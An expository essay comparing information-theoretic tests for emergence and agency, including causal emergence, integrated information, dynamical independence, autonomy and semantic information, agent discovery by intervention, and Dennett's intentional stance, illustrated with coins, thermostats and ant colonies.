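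Before scoring a grouping, Hoel checks that it is consistent with the micro level. He starts a random walker in each state, follows it for five steps, and discards the grouping if the micro and macro descriptions give different probabilities for where the walker goes. This is close to a test for lumpability, so the revised theory requires a form of closure in its first step.

The original theory picked out the one level with the most effective information. The revision instead follows a path from the full state to coarser levels and credits each level with what it adds. For the coins, one such path first merges TT with TH and then adds HT:

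| Level | Effective information | Revised score | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four arrangements | 0.81 bits | 0.41 | – |
| TT or TH, HT, HH | 0.92 bits | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Both heads or not | 1 bit | 1 | 0.42 |

Hoel calls the entropy of these gains the system's "emergent complexity". Here it is 0.87 bits out of a possible 1, since both steps contribute. But the middle level is arbitrary, because merging TT with HT, or TH with HT, would have produced the same numbers. Hoel acknowledges that relying on one path is a limitation and suggests ways to combine all the paths.

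The revision partly avoids the criticism about weights. If V is "both heads" a quarter of the time, to match the four equally likely arrangements, its determinism is still 1 but its specificity falls to 0.81. The score still rises from 0.41, but to 0.81 instead of 1.

V now scores higher than the full system because each level's information is divided by log₂ n, the most bits that level could carry. Both levels carry 0.811 bits. The full system could carry 2 bits, so its score is 0.811/2. V could carry only 1, so its score is 0.811/1.

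In one of Hoel's own examples, eight states form two groups of four, and the system moves at random within whichever group it starts in. The effective information is 1 bit for both the states and the groups, so the original theory finds no emergence. Hoel considers this a failure, because the groups are so obviously the right description. The revised score rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the groups. If each group contained 512 states instead of four, the states would score 0.1 and the gain would grow from 2/3 to 0.9, even though the extra states would add only finer detail about random motion.

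Hoel also gives a version of the score that does not divide by log₂ n. It replaces determinism with *sufficiency*, the probability of an effect given its cause. It replaces specificity with *necessity*, 1 minus the probability of the effect when that cause is absent. For the four arrangements, sufficiency averages 0.5 and necessity 0.83, so the score is 0.33. For V, both are 1 whatever the weights, so the score is 1.

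This gain doesn't depend on the weights or the denominator, but it does depend on scoring the two levels on different effects. We score TT on whether it brings about an exact arrangement, such as TH, but we score "not both heads" only on whether it brings about "not both heads". If we instead score each arrangement on its effect on V, it is fully sufficient for V's next value, and the score rises from 0.33 to 0.5. The rest of the gain, from 0.5 to 1, comes from necessity. TT is not necessary for V to stay at "not both heads", because TH or HT would have had the same effect. Hoel makes the same point about a thermostat. The temperature of the room is necessary for the thermostat's reading, but the exact positions of the particles are not, even though they may predict it.

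That is a sensible reason to call the temperature the cause. It is much less clear whether this gives the temperature causal power beyond that of the particles. In the coin system, the same reason restates the closure result that the differences between TT, TH and HT make no difference to V.

There is a related disagreement about randomness. No higher level can improve on the micro level if the micro level is deterministic and no two states lead to the same result. Suppose a hidden but deterministic and reversible procedure sets the machine's next arrangement. If we include the state of that procedure in our description, the full system already scores 1. Hoel replies that only a model of the whole universe would remove the uncertainty in this way, and that nobody would then be outside the system to intervene. That reply works for almost any model scientists use, but it implies that the amount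 of emergence depends on what the model leaves out.

### Integrated information and the borders of an agent

Integrated information theory requires the parts to be connected, while closure and effective information do not. The theory starts from conscious experience and proposes what a physical system must be like to have it, but its mathematics applies to any system of interacting parts.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, set out the calculation. They start with the system's current state, s, and measure how strongly it specifies a possible next state, s′:

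p(s′ | s) log₂ [p(s′ | s) / p(s′)]

Here p(s′) is the probability of s′ when an experimenter sets the system to each state equally often, and the calculation uses the s′ that gives the highest value. One of their examples has four units that are each on or off and follow fixed rules. The current state determines which of the 16 possible states comes next, so the value is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If one unit follows its rule only 60% of the time, the value falls to just under 2 bits. They do a similar calculation for the previous state.

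They then cut connections between parts of the system and measure how much of this information is lost. They use the cut that loses the least information relative to the most such a cut could lose. The system's integrated information, φ, is the smaller of that cut's two losses, one for causes and one for effects. For two coins that never interact, cutting them apart changes nothing, so φ is zero, as is the older measure Φ.

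When two candidate systems overlap, integrated information theory counts only the one with the higher φ. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) extended the comparison between micro and macro levels from effective information to integrated information. A coarser description can therefore have the highest φ, in which case the finer ones do not count as systems under the theory. Closure has no such rule, since many closed levels can exist in the same system.

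Albantakis and other developers of the theory have applied it to agents. They argue that an agent needs a causal border between itself and its environment, that biological agents are macroscopic, and that an agent is supposed to act on its environment. They find these features hard to reconcile with the view that the micro parts fully account for the causes. Choosing the set of parts with the highest φ provides a border, which Ψ and closure do not. But φ measures only a system's power over itself, with everything outside held fixed, so determining whether the system acts on its environment requires a separate analysis.

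The dispute over weights also applies to this theory. Marshall and colleagues hold that capturing a system's full causal power requires weighting all settings equally, an assumption Aaronson rejects for comparisons between levels.

φ can't be calculated for the coin system with this method, because the method assumes that the parts' next states are independent given the present state. From TT, each coin has a 1/3 chance of showing heads next. If the coins were independent, both would show heads 1/9 of the time, but in this system that never happens. We could treat the two coins as a single part with four states, but then there would be no connections between parts to cut.

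### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, want a macro variable to have a "life of its own", as a flock of starlings seems to, but they don't require any gain at the higher level. In one of their examples, the average position and total momentum of a galaxy's stars perfectly predict their own future under Newton's laws, so knowing where each star is doesn't improve the prediction. An arbitrary combination of the stars' positions would almost certainly lack this property.

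Barnett and Seth measure how far a macro variable V is from dynamical independence using the transfer entropy from the parts to V, which is the number of bits that the parts' history adds to a forecast based on V's own history. If it is zero, V is dynamically independent, which is the same idea as informational closure. They also allow for an environment, whose history they treat as already known. For the ants in the heated arena, we could then test whether information about individual ants improves the forecast for a colony once we know the temperature. But we have to specify the boundary between system and environment in advance.

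Barnett and Seth's main contribution is a way to search for independent macro variables without guessing them first. In a simulated system of nine variables, they ran 100 searches from random starting points for each possible number of macro dimensions. They found exactly one perfectly independent macro variable with two dimensions and one with six, and the smaller was nested inside the larger. They found no perfectly independent variable with five dimensions, though one candidate came close. They expect many complex systems to have no perfectly independent macro variables, and they treat variables that come close as informative.

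They do not claim that such a variable is an agent, and they avoid the word "autonomous" because an autonomous process should determine its own future as well as being independent of outside influences. Pure noise is dynamically independent but determines nothing. However, a variable that looks like noise may not be dynamically independent. In one of their examples, each new value of one variable combines fresh noise with a trace of the random push that another variable received a step earlier. The first variable looks like pure noise on its own, but someone who knows the history of both can work out the push and predict part of its next value.

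Barnett and Seth say that the apparent autonomy of an emergent process is "in the eye of a beholder blind to the micro-level dynamics". This is nearly the opposite of Hoel's claim that the agent description is real.

Barnett and Seth object to Hoel's account because many systems with continuous states have no uniform distribution, so nobody can set all their states equally often. They add that even where a uniform distribution exists, it may not reflect causation as it actually happens. Hoel answers that independence and closure show only that a compression is valid. Suppose a system stays forever in whichever of its eight states it starts in, and we merge those states into two groups of four. The groups are closed, but they carry 1 bit where the states carry 3, and their revised score is no higher than the states' score, so on Hoel's account they contribute nothing causally.

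### The coins under each test

| Test | All four arrangements | Both heads or not (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective information, even weights at each level | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information, matching weights | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Revised score, even weights at each level | 0.41 | 1 |
| Revised score, matching weights | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Transfer entropy from the coins | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated information | Not defined | Not defined |

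V qualifies as a higher level under every test that applies to the coins. It is closed and dynamically independent, and it scores highest under both versions of Hoel's theory. Its Ψ is 0.19 bits when the two coins are the parts and all four arrangements are equally likely. The gain in effective information has the same value only by coincidence, because Ψ compares V with each coin separately, while effective information compares V with both coins together.

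The accounts differ on what makes V special. In the original version of Hoel's theory, V has more causal power than the arrangements. In the revised version, V adds to what the arrangements contribute, but so does the arbitrary middle level. Under closure and dynamical independence, V has no more causal power than the arrangements, and it is special because its own past is enough to predict its future.

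They also disagree about which other levels to admit. There are 15 ways to group the four arrangements. Hoel's consistency check rejects the nine that merge HH with some, but not all, of the other arrangements. One of the nine groups the arrangements by whether the coins match, which merges HH with TT. From HH the coins will certainly match at the next step, while from TT they match with probability 1/3.

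Given an unlimited record, however, all 15 groupings are dynamically independent. If the coins have ever failed to match, they are not stuck on two heads, and they will match at the next step with probability 1/3 whatever they show now. If they have always matched, they are almost certainly stuck. In both cases, seeing the faces does not improve the prediction of whether they will match next. With only the latest reading, the faces would add 0.23 bits, so whether an experimenter finds this level dynamically independent depends on how much of its past she uses.

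## What must be added to a higher level to get an agent?

The number of molecules in one chamber of a gas is a closed level, and the parity of three coins carries synergy about its own future, but neither is an agent. The count has no boundary of its own, because the walls of the container hold the molecules together, and it neither senses nor acts. It tends to return to the middle of its range after a disturbance, so by Babcock and McShea's standard it may have a minimal goal, like the rock falling down a well. But the gas is no worse off if all the molecules end up on one side. The parity has even less in common with an agent, since it never changes.

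Making the system larger does not make it an agent. The count in a gas of a trillion molecules carries more bits about its own future than the count in a smaller gas, but it still cannot succeed or fail. Building the system out of agents is not enough either. The headcount of a refugee camp is a count of people, who are agents, but the headcount itself cannot succeed or fail. Emergence is therefore not sufficient for agency under either family of tests.

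Rosas and colleagues similarly note that theoretical biologists have often regarded causal closure as necessary but not sufficient for a living system to survive. They argue that closure matters because organisms survive by intervening on themselves and their surroundings. At a closed level, organisms can do this with easy interventions, like warming a glass of water, and don't have to steer single molecules.

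It is less clear whether closure is necessary for agency, because an agent has to respond to its surroundings, and doing so can prevent closure.

### The clock and the thermostat

Suppose a thermostat checks a room once an hour. It switches the heater on for the next hour if the room is too cold and off if the room is too warm. An hour of heating leaves the room too warm nine times out of ten, and an hour without heating leaves it too cold nine times out of ten. A clock on the wall shows only whether the hour is odd or even.

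We record the clock, the heater and the room at the end of each hour, just before the thermostat switches. The clock's present state determines its next one, so it provides 1 bit of information about the clock's future. The clock is closed because the room can't add to that information.

The heater's setting is harder to predict from its own past. If the heater has been on, the room is probably too warm, so the heater will probably go off. The setting therefore carries 0.531 bits about the next setting. Checking the room provides the other 0.469 bits, so the thermostat is not closed. (If we recorded just after the switch, the setting would already reflect the reading and the room would add nothing. But a real room at 10 °C needs heating for longer than one at 17 °C, and the setting alone never shows which it is.)

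The room passes the test for closure. Its temperature determines the thermostat's next setting, so once we know the temperature, the present setting doesn't help us predict the next temperature. The thermostat fails the test, even though it is the only one of the two that responds to its surroundings in order to regulate something.

This result would change if an hour of heating always warmed the room and an hour without it always cooled the room. The setting would then alternate, and the thermostat would be closed, but we could replace it with a clock. Thermostats are useful because people open windows and the weather changes, and a thermostat's own history doesn't predict those events.

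This problem applies only to predictive closure. Barandiaran and colleagues describe a cell with a different kind of closure, in which a network of processes sustains itself. A cell can have this kind of closure while food and signals come in from outside.

### Two repairs

One fix is to require that the agent and its environment be closed together. As a pair, the heater's setting and the room's temperature may predict their own future as accurately as a record of every air molecule would. If so, the pair is a closed level even though the thermostat alone is not, and we can study the thermostat without tracking molecules. However, joint closure doesn't show where the thermostat ends and the room begins, and the clock and the room also meet this requirement as a pair.

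The other repair is to take whatever comes from outside as given and ask only how the system responds. Barnett and Seth do this when they treat the environment's history as already known. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) develop a fuller version for testing AI agents in simulated worlds before deployment. They ask how simple such a world can be without the agent being able to tell it from a full simulation. The world only has to give the right probability of each outcome for every sequence of actions. They call these probabilities the *interface*. A world for a simple robot can therefore leave out the quantum physics of the whole planet.

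To find the smallest predictive model of an interface, they sort histories as an ε-machine does, but each history now includes both actions and outcomes. Two histories belong together if

p(future outcomes | history A, future actions) = p(future outcomes | history B, future actions)

for every sequence of future actions and outcomes. The resulting model is the *ε-transducer*. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri show that any model that uses only past information reduces to it once we merge the states that behave alike. Smaller models of the same interface sometimes exist, but they may require negative "probabilities", and nobody can run such a model step by step to see what state it is in.

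In their paper, the inputs are the agent's actions and the model describes the world. The same mathematics can describe an agent if we swap the roles, so that the inputs are what it senses and the outputs are what it does. The thermostat then has a single state, because the reading alone determines the next setting. A thermostat that turns the heater on below 18 °C, turns it off above 20 °C and otherwise leaves it alone has two states, because between those temperatures its output depends on what it did before. The clock also has two states, but no input affects it. The thermostat now counts as closed, because once we know its readings, the details of its wiring don't help predict what it does.

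Adding inputs also changes which levels are closed. In the gas of two molecules, we don't need to know which molecule is on the left to predict the count. But suppose someone can push molecule 1 into the left chamber. If molecule 2 is already there, the push raises the count to two, but if molecule 1 is already there, the count stays at one. The count is no longer closed, because states can be grouped together only if they respond alike to every available action.

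With this repair, the thermostat counts as an agent again, but so do pianos and light switches, which have inputs and outputs but no goals. The repair also assumes that we already know which variables belong to the agent and which to its surroundings.

### Boundary and autonomy

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, try to find that boundary from data. They start with an arbitrary split into a system S and an environment E, and ask how much the two together reveal about the system's next state, S′. They divide this information in two ways:

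I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S)

I(S, E; S′) = I(E; S′) + I(S; S′ | E)

The first line attributes to the system everything it can predict by itself. Its first term, A\*, is one measure of *autonomy*, and its second term, nC, is *non-closure*, or what the environment adds. The second line attributes as much as possible to the environment. The remainder, I(S; S′ | E), is a second measure of autonomy, A. The difference A\* − A is *non-trivial informational closure*. It is high when a system carries so much information about its environment that the environment can add little.

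| System | A\* | nC | A | A\* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Thermostat | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Thermostat with a perfect heater | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin that copies a freshly tossed coin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First coin in the XOR system | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

All values in the table are in bits. The clock and the thermostat with a perfect heater are equally closed, so closure alone can't distinguish them, but the difference A\* − A can. The clock doesn't depend on the room, whereas all the information the heater's setting gives about its next value comes through the room.

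This difference is also the redundancy between system and environment minus their synergy, so it is ambiguous in the same way as interaction information. Krakauer and colleagues (2014) expect it to be high when an individual and its environment have "complex synergistic relationships", but synergy lowers it in their formula, as the XOR system shows. They also expect single organisms to have a high A and colonies to have a high A\* − A. By that standard, a thermostat with a good heater resembles a colony. The published version, *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020), distinguishes organismal, colonial and driven forms of individuality, which differ in how far they depend on the environment and how much information they inherit.

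Krakauer and colleagues look for a boundary by moving variables from the environment into the system one at a time. If autonomy rises and non-closure falls, the variable probably belongs to the individual. They stop when adding another variable no longer improves the prediction.

Awkwardly, this procedure gives the thermostat no boundary of its own. Adding the room raises A\* from 0.531 to 1 bit and reduces non-closure from 0.469 to zero, so the room belongs to the individual. Adding the unrelated clock also raises A\* by 1 bit but leaves non-closure unchanged, so the clock is excluded only if we require both criteria. If autonomy were the only criterion, a hundred untouched coins in different towns would count as one large individual, because each coin adds 1 bit.

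Krakauer and colleagues prove that neither measure of autonomy can fall as a system grows. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* gives a stricter rule, under which a set of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and any addition makes the prediction worse. This rule needs a measure that can fall, so A\* cannot be used in its original form.

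Searching every possible boundary also takes a lot of computation. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is about 69 billion for 36 ants.

An even more serious limitation is that measures of autonomy cannot distinguish a thermostat that regulates a room from one that drives it to an extreme. If the heater is wired backwards, so that "on" cools the room and "off" warms it, the thermostat makes the room colder when it is already too cold, and the room stays at one extreme for ten hours on average. Yet every number in the thermostat's row of the table stays the same, because the present setting predicts the next one just as well as before, although it now predicts that the heater will stay as it is instead of switching.

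### Information that matters to the system

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) bring in success and failure by asking which information helps a system keep existing. They measure the system's *viability*, or degree of existence, by its entropy, with lower entropy meaning higher viability. This is because living things can occupy only a tiny fraction of the arrangements their atoms allow, and a system with high entropy is unlikely to be in any small set of states.

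They then scramble what the system knows. Take many copies of the system, each in its own surroundings, and reassign the systems to surroundings at random. This destroys the mutual information between the two but leaves everything else about them alone. After letting both the original and the scrambled copies run for a chosen time, compare them:

value of information = entropy of the scrambled systems − entropy of the original systems

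Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare rocks, hurricanes and birds, and only the birds have information that matters to them. If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the next year. If we move hurricanes to other places with warm sea and cold air, they are about as strong an hour later. But if we move birds that have hidden food for the winter to other forests, they can't find it and more of them die.

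Full scrambling doesn't show which bits mattered, so the next step is to scramble as much as possible without reducing viability. This is done by merging states of the environment so that the system can no longer distinguish them. The mutual information that remains is the *semantic information*.

In their simulation, food is in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is and moves towards it, then eats when it is within one place of the food. It dies if it goes too long without eating. Knowing the exact place takes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. That takes 1.37 bits, so about 60% of the agent's information is semantic. After five steps, fully scrambling the agent's information has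 lowered its viability by 22.1 bits, or about 9.5 bits for each bit of information lost.

The value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if it sensed nothing. Unlike autonomy, this measure therefore distinguishes using information well from using it badly.

For information that a system gathers over time, Kolchinsky and Wolpert instead scramble the transfer entropy from the environment to the system. The system starts as before, but at each step it responds as if it had taken its reading from a random environment. A bacterium swimming towards food would lose viability under this test, but a thermostat would not, because wrong readings don't make it rust any faster. If we took the whole house as the system, it might lose viability too, since the pipes could freeze.

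The comparison between hurricanes and birds depends on which surroundings we include. Hurricanes score low because the scrambling moves them only to other warm seas. If it could also move them to deserts, some would soon die out, and their location would count as valuable information. Stored information of this kind may show only that a system is in the right place, not that it has sensed anything.

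Entropy is also an imperfect substitute for a norm. It measures how widely probability is spread across states, regardless of which states are good for the system. The simulated agent's death counts as a loss because a dead agent can be in a great many states. If starvation turned every agent to stone in one fixed position, entropy would be zero and viability would be at its maximum. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee that a system keeps its identity. Viability could instead be defined as the probability that the system is in a set of viable states, but someone would have to specify that set, which is extremely difficult even when the system is a bacterium.

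The scientist chooses the viability function, the timescale, and the split between system and environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that a system must keep existing to pursue almost any goal over time, so viability is less arbitrary than a goal chosen for one case. They also suggest that agents might be detected automatically by searching for the split and timescale with the most semantic information.

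### Adapting to changed consequences

Many goals have little to do with survival. A thermostat's apparent goal is a comfortable room, and a chess player's is to win. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that applies to goals of any kind: change what a system's actions achieve and see whether its behaviour changes too. In one of the paper's examples, a rock that happens to be the right size blocks a pipe as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to it.

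In their worked example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gives the mouse a 70% chance of cheese, compared with 30% for choosing left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so bad that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, left becomes the better choice.

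To find out whether the mouse is pursuing the cheese, the experimenter varies the rules of the setup over many trials, so that the mouse has time to learn:

1. She changes where the cheese usually is. If the mouse changes its choice, its behaviour depends on the cheese.
2. She makes the mouse's position independent of its choice, then moves the cheese again. If the mouse no longer responds, it was responding before because its choice made a difference.
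3. She makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, then changes the ice. If the mouse ignores the change, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the choice is then a *decision* and the cheese is its *utility*. They prove that an algorithm based on such experiments correctly identifies every decision and utility under strong assumptions. For example, agents must always respond optimally, and the experimenter must be free to change every rule. Without these assumptions, the algorithm may find decisions where there are none.

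A thermostat fails the test. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with its design process* as an agent. In reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns from rewards, they count the training process as an agent but usually not the trained system, because its behaviour no longer changes. By the same definition, a trained system would pass if it detected partway through a task that its actions had new effects and changed its behaviour in response.

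The test is stricter than the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, who count a bacterium swimming towards food as an agent. If the bacterium kept following a chemical that no longer led to food, it would fail the test on its own and pass only when considered together with its evolution. That seems too strict for an account of agents in general, since an animal can act for its own good without being able to revise every behaviour. The test is more reasonable as a way to tell whether a system is pursuing a particular outcome.

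It also doesn't draw a boundary around the agent. For the firm, it would identify the price as a decision and profit as its utility, but not whether the firm or its pricing manager is adapting. Gal and Kronauer varied the heat and the size of their ant colonies. To test for a goal, they would have to vary what leaving the nest achieves, for example by repeatedly making the floor hotter outside than inside. Even if the colony learned to stay, we would still need to know whether each ant had learned separately.

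Experiments of this kind can reveal causal relationships as well as a goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) simulates a doctor whose patients may have two related conditions that the experimenter cannot observe. By changing how common the conditions are and watching how the doctor's treatments change, the experimenter can work out how the conditions are related and whether one causes the other. These inferences remained accurate even when the doctor often chose a worse treatment. However, the simulation calculates the best treatment in each case and then adds errors, so it does not test the method on a doctor who has to learn.

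### A three-level hierarchy

Behaviour can mislead even in careful experiments, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, therefore classify systems by how they transform what they receive. Writing I for the input, R for the response and ε for random noise, they define three classes:

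- Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t). The system scales its input and passes it on. The scale α may vary over time but never depends on the input. Examples include simple reflexes and ordinary resistors.
- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). The system transforms its input by a fixed rule, T, which may discard information or use a memory of past inputs. An electronic filter is an example.
- Class III: R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)] + ε(t), with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t)). The rule itself changes in response to the system's own outputs. Examples include networks of living neurons.

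Kagan and colleagues argue that Class III is necessary for genuine agency, but they don't claim that it is sufficient.

The thermostat shows how hard the classes are to apply. Kagan and colleagues put "on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although these are two names for the same kind of control. Class II fits their equations better. In Class I, we can recover the input from the output, apart from noise, but when a heater is on, we can infer only that the room is cold, not whether it is 5 °C or 15 °C.

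Their simulated thermostat doesn't settle the matter, because its switch runs on a fixed schedule and ignores the input, which makes the thermostat more like the clock.

They compare this switch with two versions of a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. One version follows a fixed rule, while the other also adjusts its sensitivity and baseline according to its recent activity, which puts it in Class III. To detect memory, they plot output against input as the input rises and falls. The switch produces two straight lines. The fixed memristor repeats the same loop, because its output depends on its history. The adaptive memristor also produces a loop, but it gradually shifts.

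To detect adaptation, they feed in a wave that speeds up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and measure how strongly the output follows the input in successive four-second windows. The strength settles to a constant for the fixed memristor but rises for the adaptive one. A changing response to this input is weak evidence of adaptation, because a filter that blocks frequencies above about 1 cycle per second belongs to Class II, yet its response would fall from nearly 1 to about 0.01 over the same range without any change in its rule. Their other measure, the delay between input and output, is more convincing because with that measure the input repeats exactly. The delay stays constant for the fixed memristor and grows slowly for the adaptive one.

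Class III is also easy to reach. Suppose a thermostat raises its switching temperature by a tenth of a degree every time it turns the heater on. Its rule now depends on its own past outputs, as the equations require, but it only makes the house steadily hotter. The equations place no condition on what the outputs achieve, so a Class III system can fail Kenton and colleagues' test completely.

Whether a system belongs to Class II or Class III also depends on how we describe it. If we treat the switching temperature as part of the thermostat's memory, the rule for updating that memory never changes, and the same thermostat belongs to Class II. We can redescribe any system that fits the Class III equations in this way, because G is itself a fixed rule.

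## Is agency in the system or in the way it is described?

A thermostat that keeps raising its switching temperature can belong to Class II or Class III, depending on how we describe it. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that agency in general depends on description in a similar way. On their view, calling something an agent means adopting a method of predicting it, and the label is justified if the method succeeds.

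### The intentional stance

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three methods of prediction. From the *physical stance*, we predict what a system will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable in this way.

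Dennett excludes systems whose behaviour the intentional stance does not help us predict. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and invented the beliefs to fit. The stance does help with a chess player, because it narrows the legal moves in a typical position to the half dozen or so that have anything to recommend them.

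The definition also seems to make agency depend on the limitations of whoever is predicting. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every particle on Wall Street without thinking about beliefs. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians foresee the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other motions would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't see this have missed a fact about the world. This is close to causal closure, where some differences among the parts don't affect what happens next at the higher level. Dennett holds that the observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it works is an objective matter.

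### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes the idea more precise with a picture of 900 black and white dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars with some errors, we can send a short description of the bars and a list of the errors. The list takes about 730 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong, so this method still saves bits, but it saves none when half are wrong. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

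Several patterns can be real at once. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using only the bars, while Brown has also found some order in the errors. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones's easier calculation allows more bets, so both can get rich. Dennett sees no reason to say that only one of them has found the real pattern.

Dennett's largest example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. Some configurations of cells work as a general-purpose computer, so in principle one of them could play chess against itself. He quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine of this kind would have about 10 trillion cells. We could predict the chess-playing configuration's next move perfectly by updating every cell through a few hundred thousand steps, or we could work out White's best move and expect the machine to play it. The second method sometimes fails,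 because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it takes far less work.

Compression is an awkward test for higher levels, though. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the practice of data scientists undermines the usual justification for using it. One difficulty is that, in the gas of two molecules, the number of molecules on the left is not a compressed copy of the full state, because it leaves out which molecule is where. Dennett allows inexact copies that keep only the pattern important to us, but then the result depends partly on our interests.

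Prediction avoids some of this trouble. The Bactra Review's review of Dennett's essay collection *Brainchildren* points out that he looks for patterns in a single signal, and that reproducing the statistics of many signals is easier. A list of random coin tosses cannot be compressed, but anyone can produce another with the same statistics by tossing a coin. For this task, the review recommends Jim Crutchfield's method, which produces the ε-machine.

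The intentional stance, which treats a system as an agent, cannot predict behavior better than the system's ε-machine does, because no description based on the same past can. But "it plays to win" is much easier to write down and use than a list of a chess program's causal states, and it may still hold in positions that never came up in the data.

### Four choices behind every verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that one must choose a reference frame before judging whether a system is an agent. They start from the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, treat adaptivity as a separate condition, and claim that each of the four resulting conditions depends on a choice of frame.

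The first choice is where to draw the system's boundary. A person feeling their way with a stick can be described as one system or two. A learning program can be defined to include its random number generator and whole neural network, or only the network's last few layers, and its best strategy can depend on which definition is used.

To decide whether the system is the source of its actions, we have to choose causal variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the agents their method finds depend on this choice.

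Attributing goals to a system requires a principle for separating meaningful goals from trivial ones. Without one, we could say that a broken thermostat that always outputs "20 °C" has the goal of doing so. A mathematical version of this problem arises in research on inferring goals from behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero to a system, then everything it does is optimal, so behaviour alone never rules out this empty goal. Researchers have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

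Finally, we have to decide which changes count as adaptation. A program whose output depends on its input through a fixed rule is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They show convincingly that these choices are unavoidable, but their argument that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing, since some frames may be better than others. They themselves suggest that we might choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power, which is roughly Dennett's position.

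An online essay, *a phylogeny of agents*, applies the argument to ants. An economist may describe a foraging colony as a market in which scent trails work like prices, a biologist as a single organism, and a cognitive scientist as a system that processes information. The essay treats these as different kinds of agency, each suited to different predictions. But the three descriptions are rivals only if they predict different behaviour. If all three predict that a colony will abandon a trail when the food runs out, seeing it do so gives no reason to prefer one of them.

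### The case for a fact about the system

Kagan and colleagues object in a footnote that if agency depends on the frame of reference, it is a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. More broadly, they study mechanisms because behaviour can mislead in both directions. The best poker player may lose because of bad cards, and a system without agency may imitate one that has it.

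The footnote's conclusion that agency is "not objective" does not follow from its being "relative". A passenger sitting on a train has a speed of zero relative to the train and perhaps 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track, and both figures are objective. However, physicists can convert one figure into the other and identify which quantities are the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, so Kagan and colleagues are right that the position is incomplete.

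We also need a frame when we look at the mechanism. The classes that Kagan and colleagues propose depend on what we count as a system's rule and what we count as its memory, as the thermostat shows.

Dennett has a partial answer to the worry about imitation. A simple thermostat would work just as well if we connected it to a water tank or a train, so nothing inside it determines whether its supposed beliefs are about heat, water or speed. If we give it eyes that recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything but heating a room. So when we successfully predict a system that copes with many different situations, we can infer a good deal about what must be going on inside it. We can infer much less about simple systems, which are the hard cases in this debate.

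### What the mathematics leaves open

Whether a particular grouping is closed is a mathematical fact once we have fixed the system's full state, the time step and the probabilities. But neither family of tools determines those choices.

The time step can change the result. In the transfer system, the second coin is not closed if we record the coins every minute, because it copies the first. If we record them every two minutes, the second coin's next recorded face comes from a toss made between recordings. Nothing already recorded helps to predict that face, so the second coin is closed.

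Ψ depends on the system's starting probabilities. If two coins are left untouched and all four arrangements are equally common, Ψ is 1 bit for the feature "whether the coins match". If someone always lays the coins down with the same face up, that feature never varies and Ψ is zero, even though the coins haven't changed. Closure can be more robust, since a strongly lumpable level stays closed however the system starts.

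Closure is also less a matter of perspective than emergence by decomposition, in that it does not depend on how the system is divided into parts. Describing the same coins by different variables can change Ψ but not whether a level is closed, because closure depends only on the full state.

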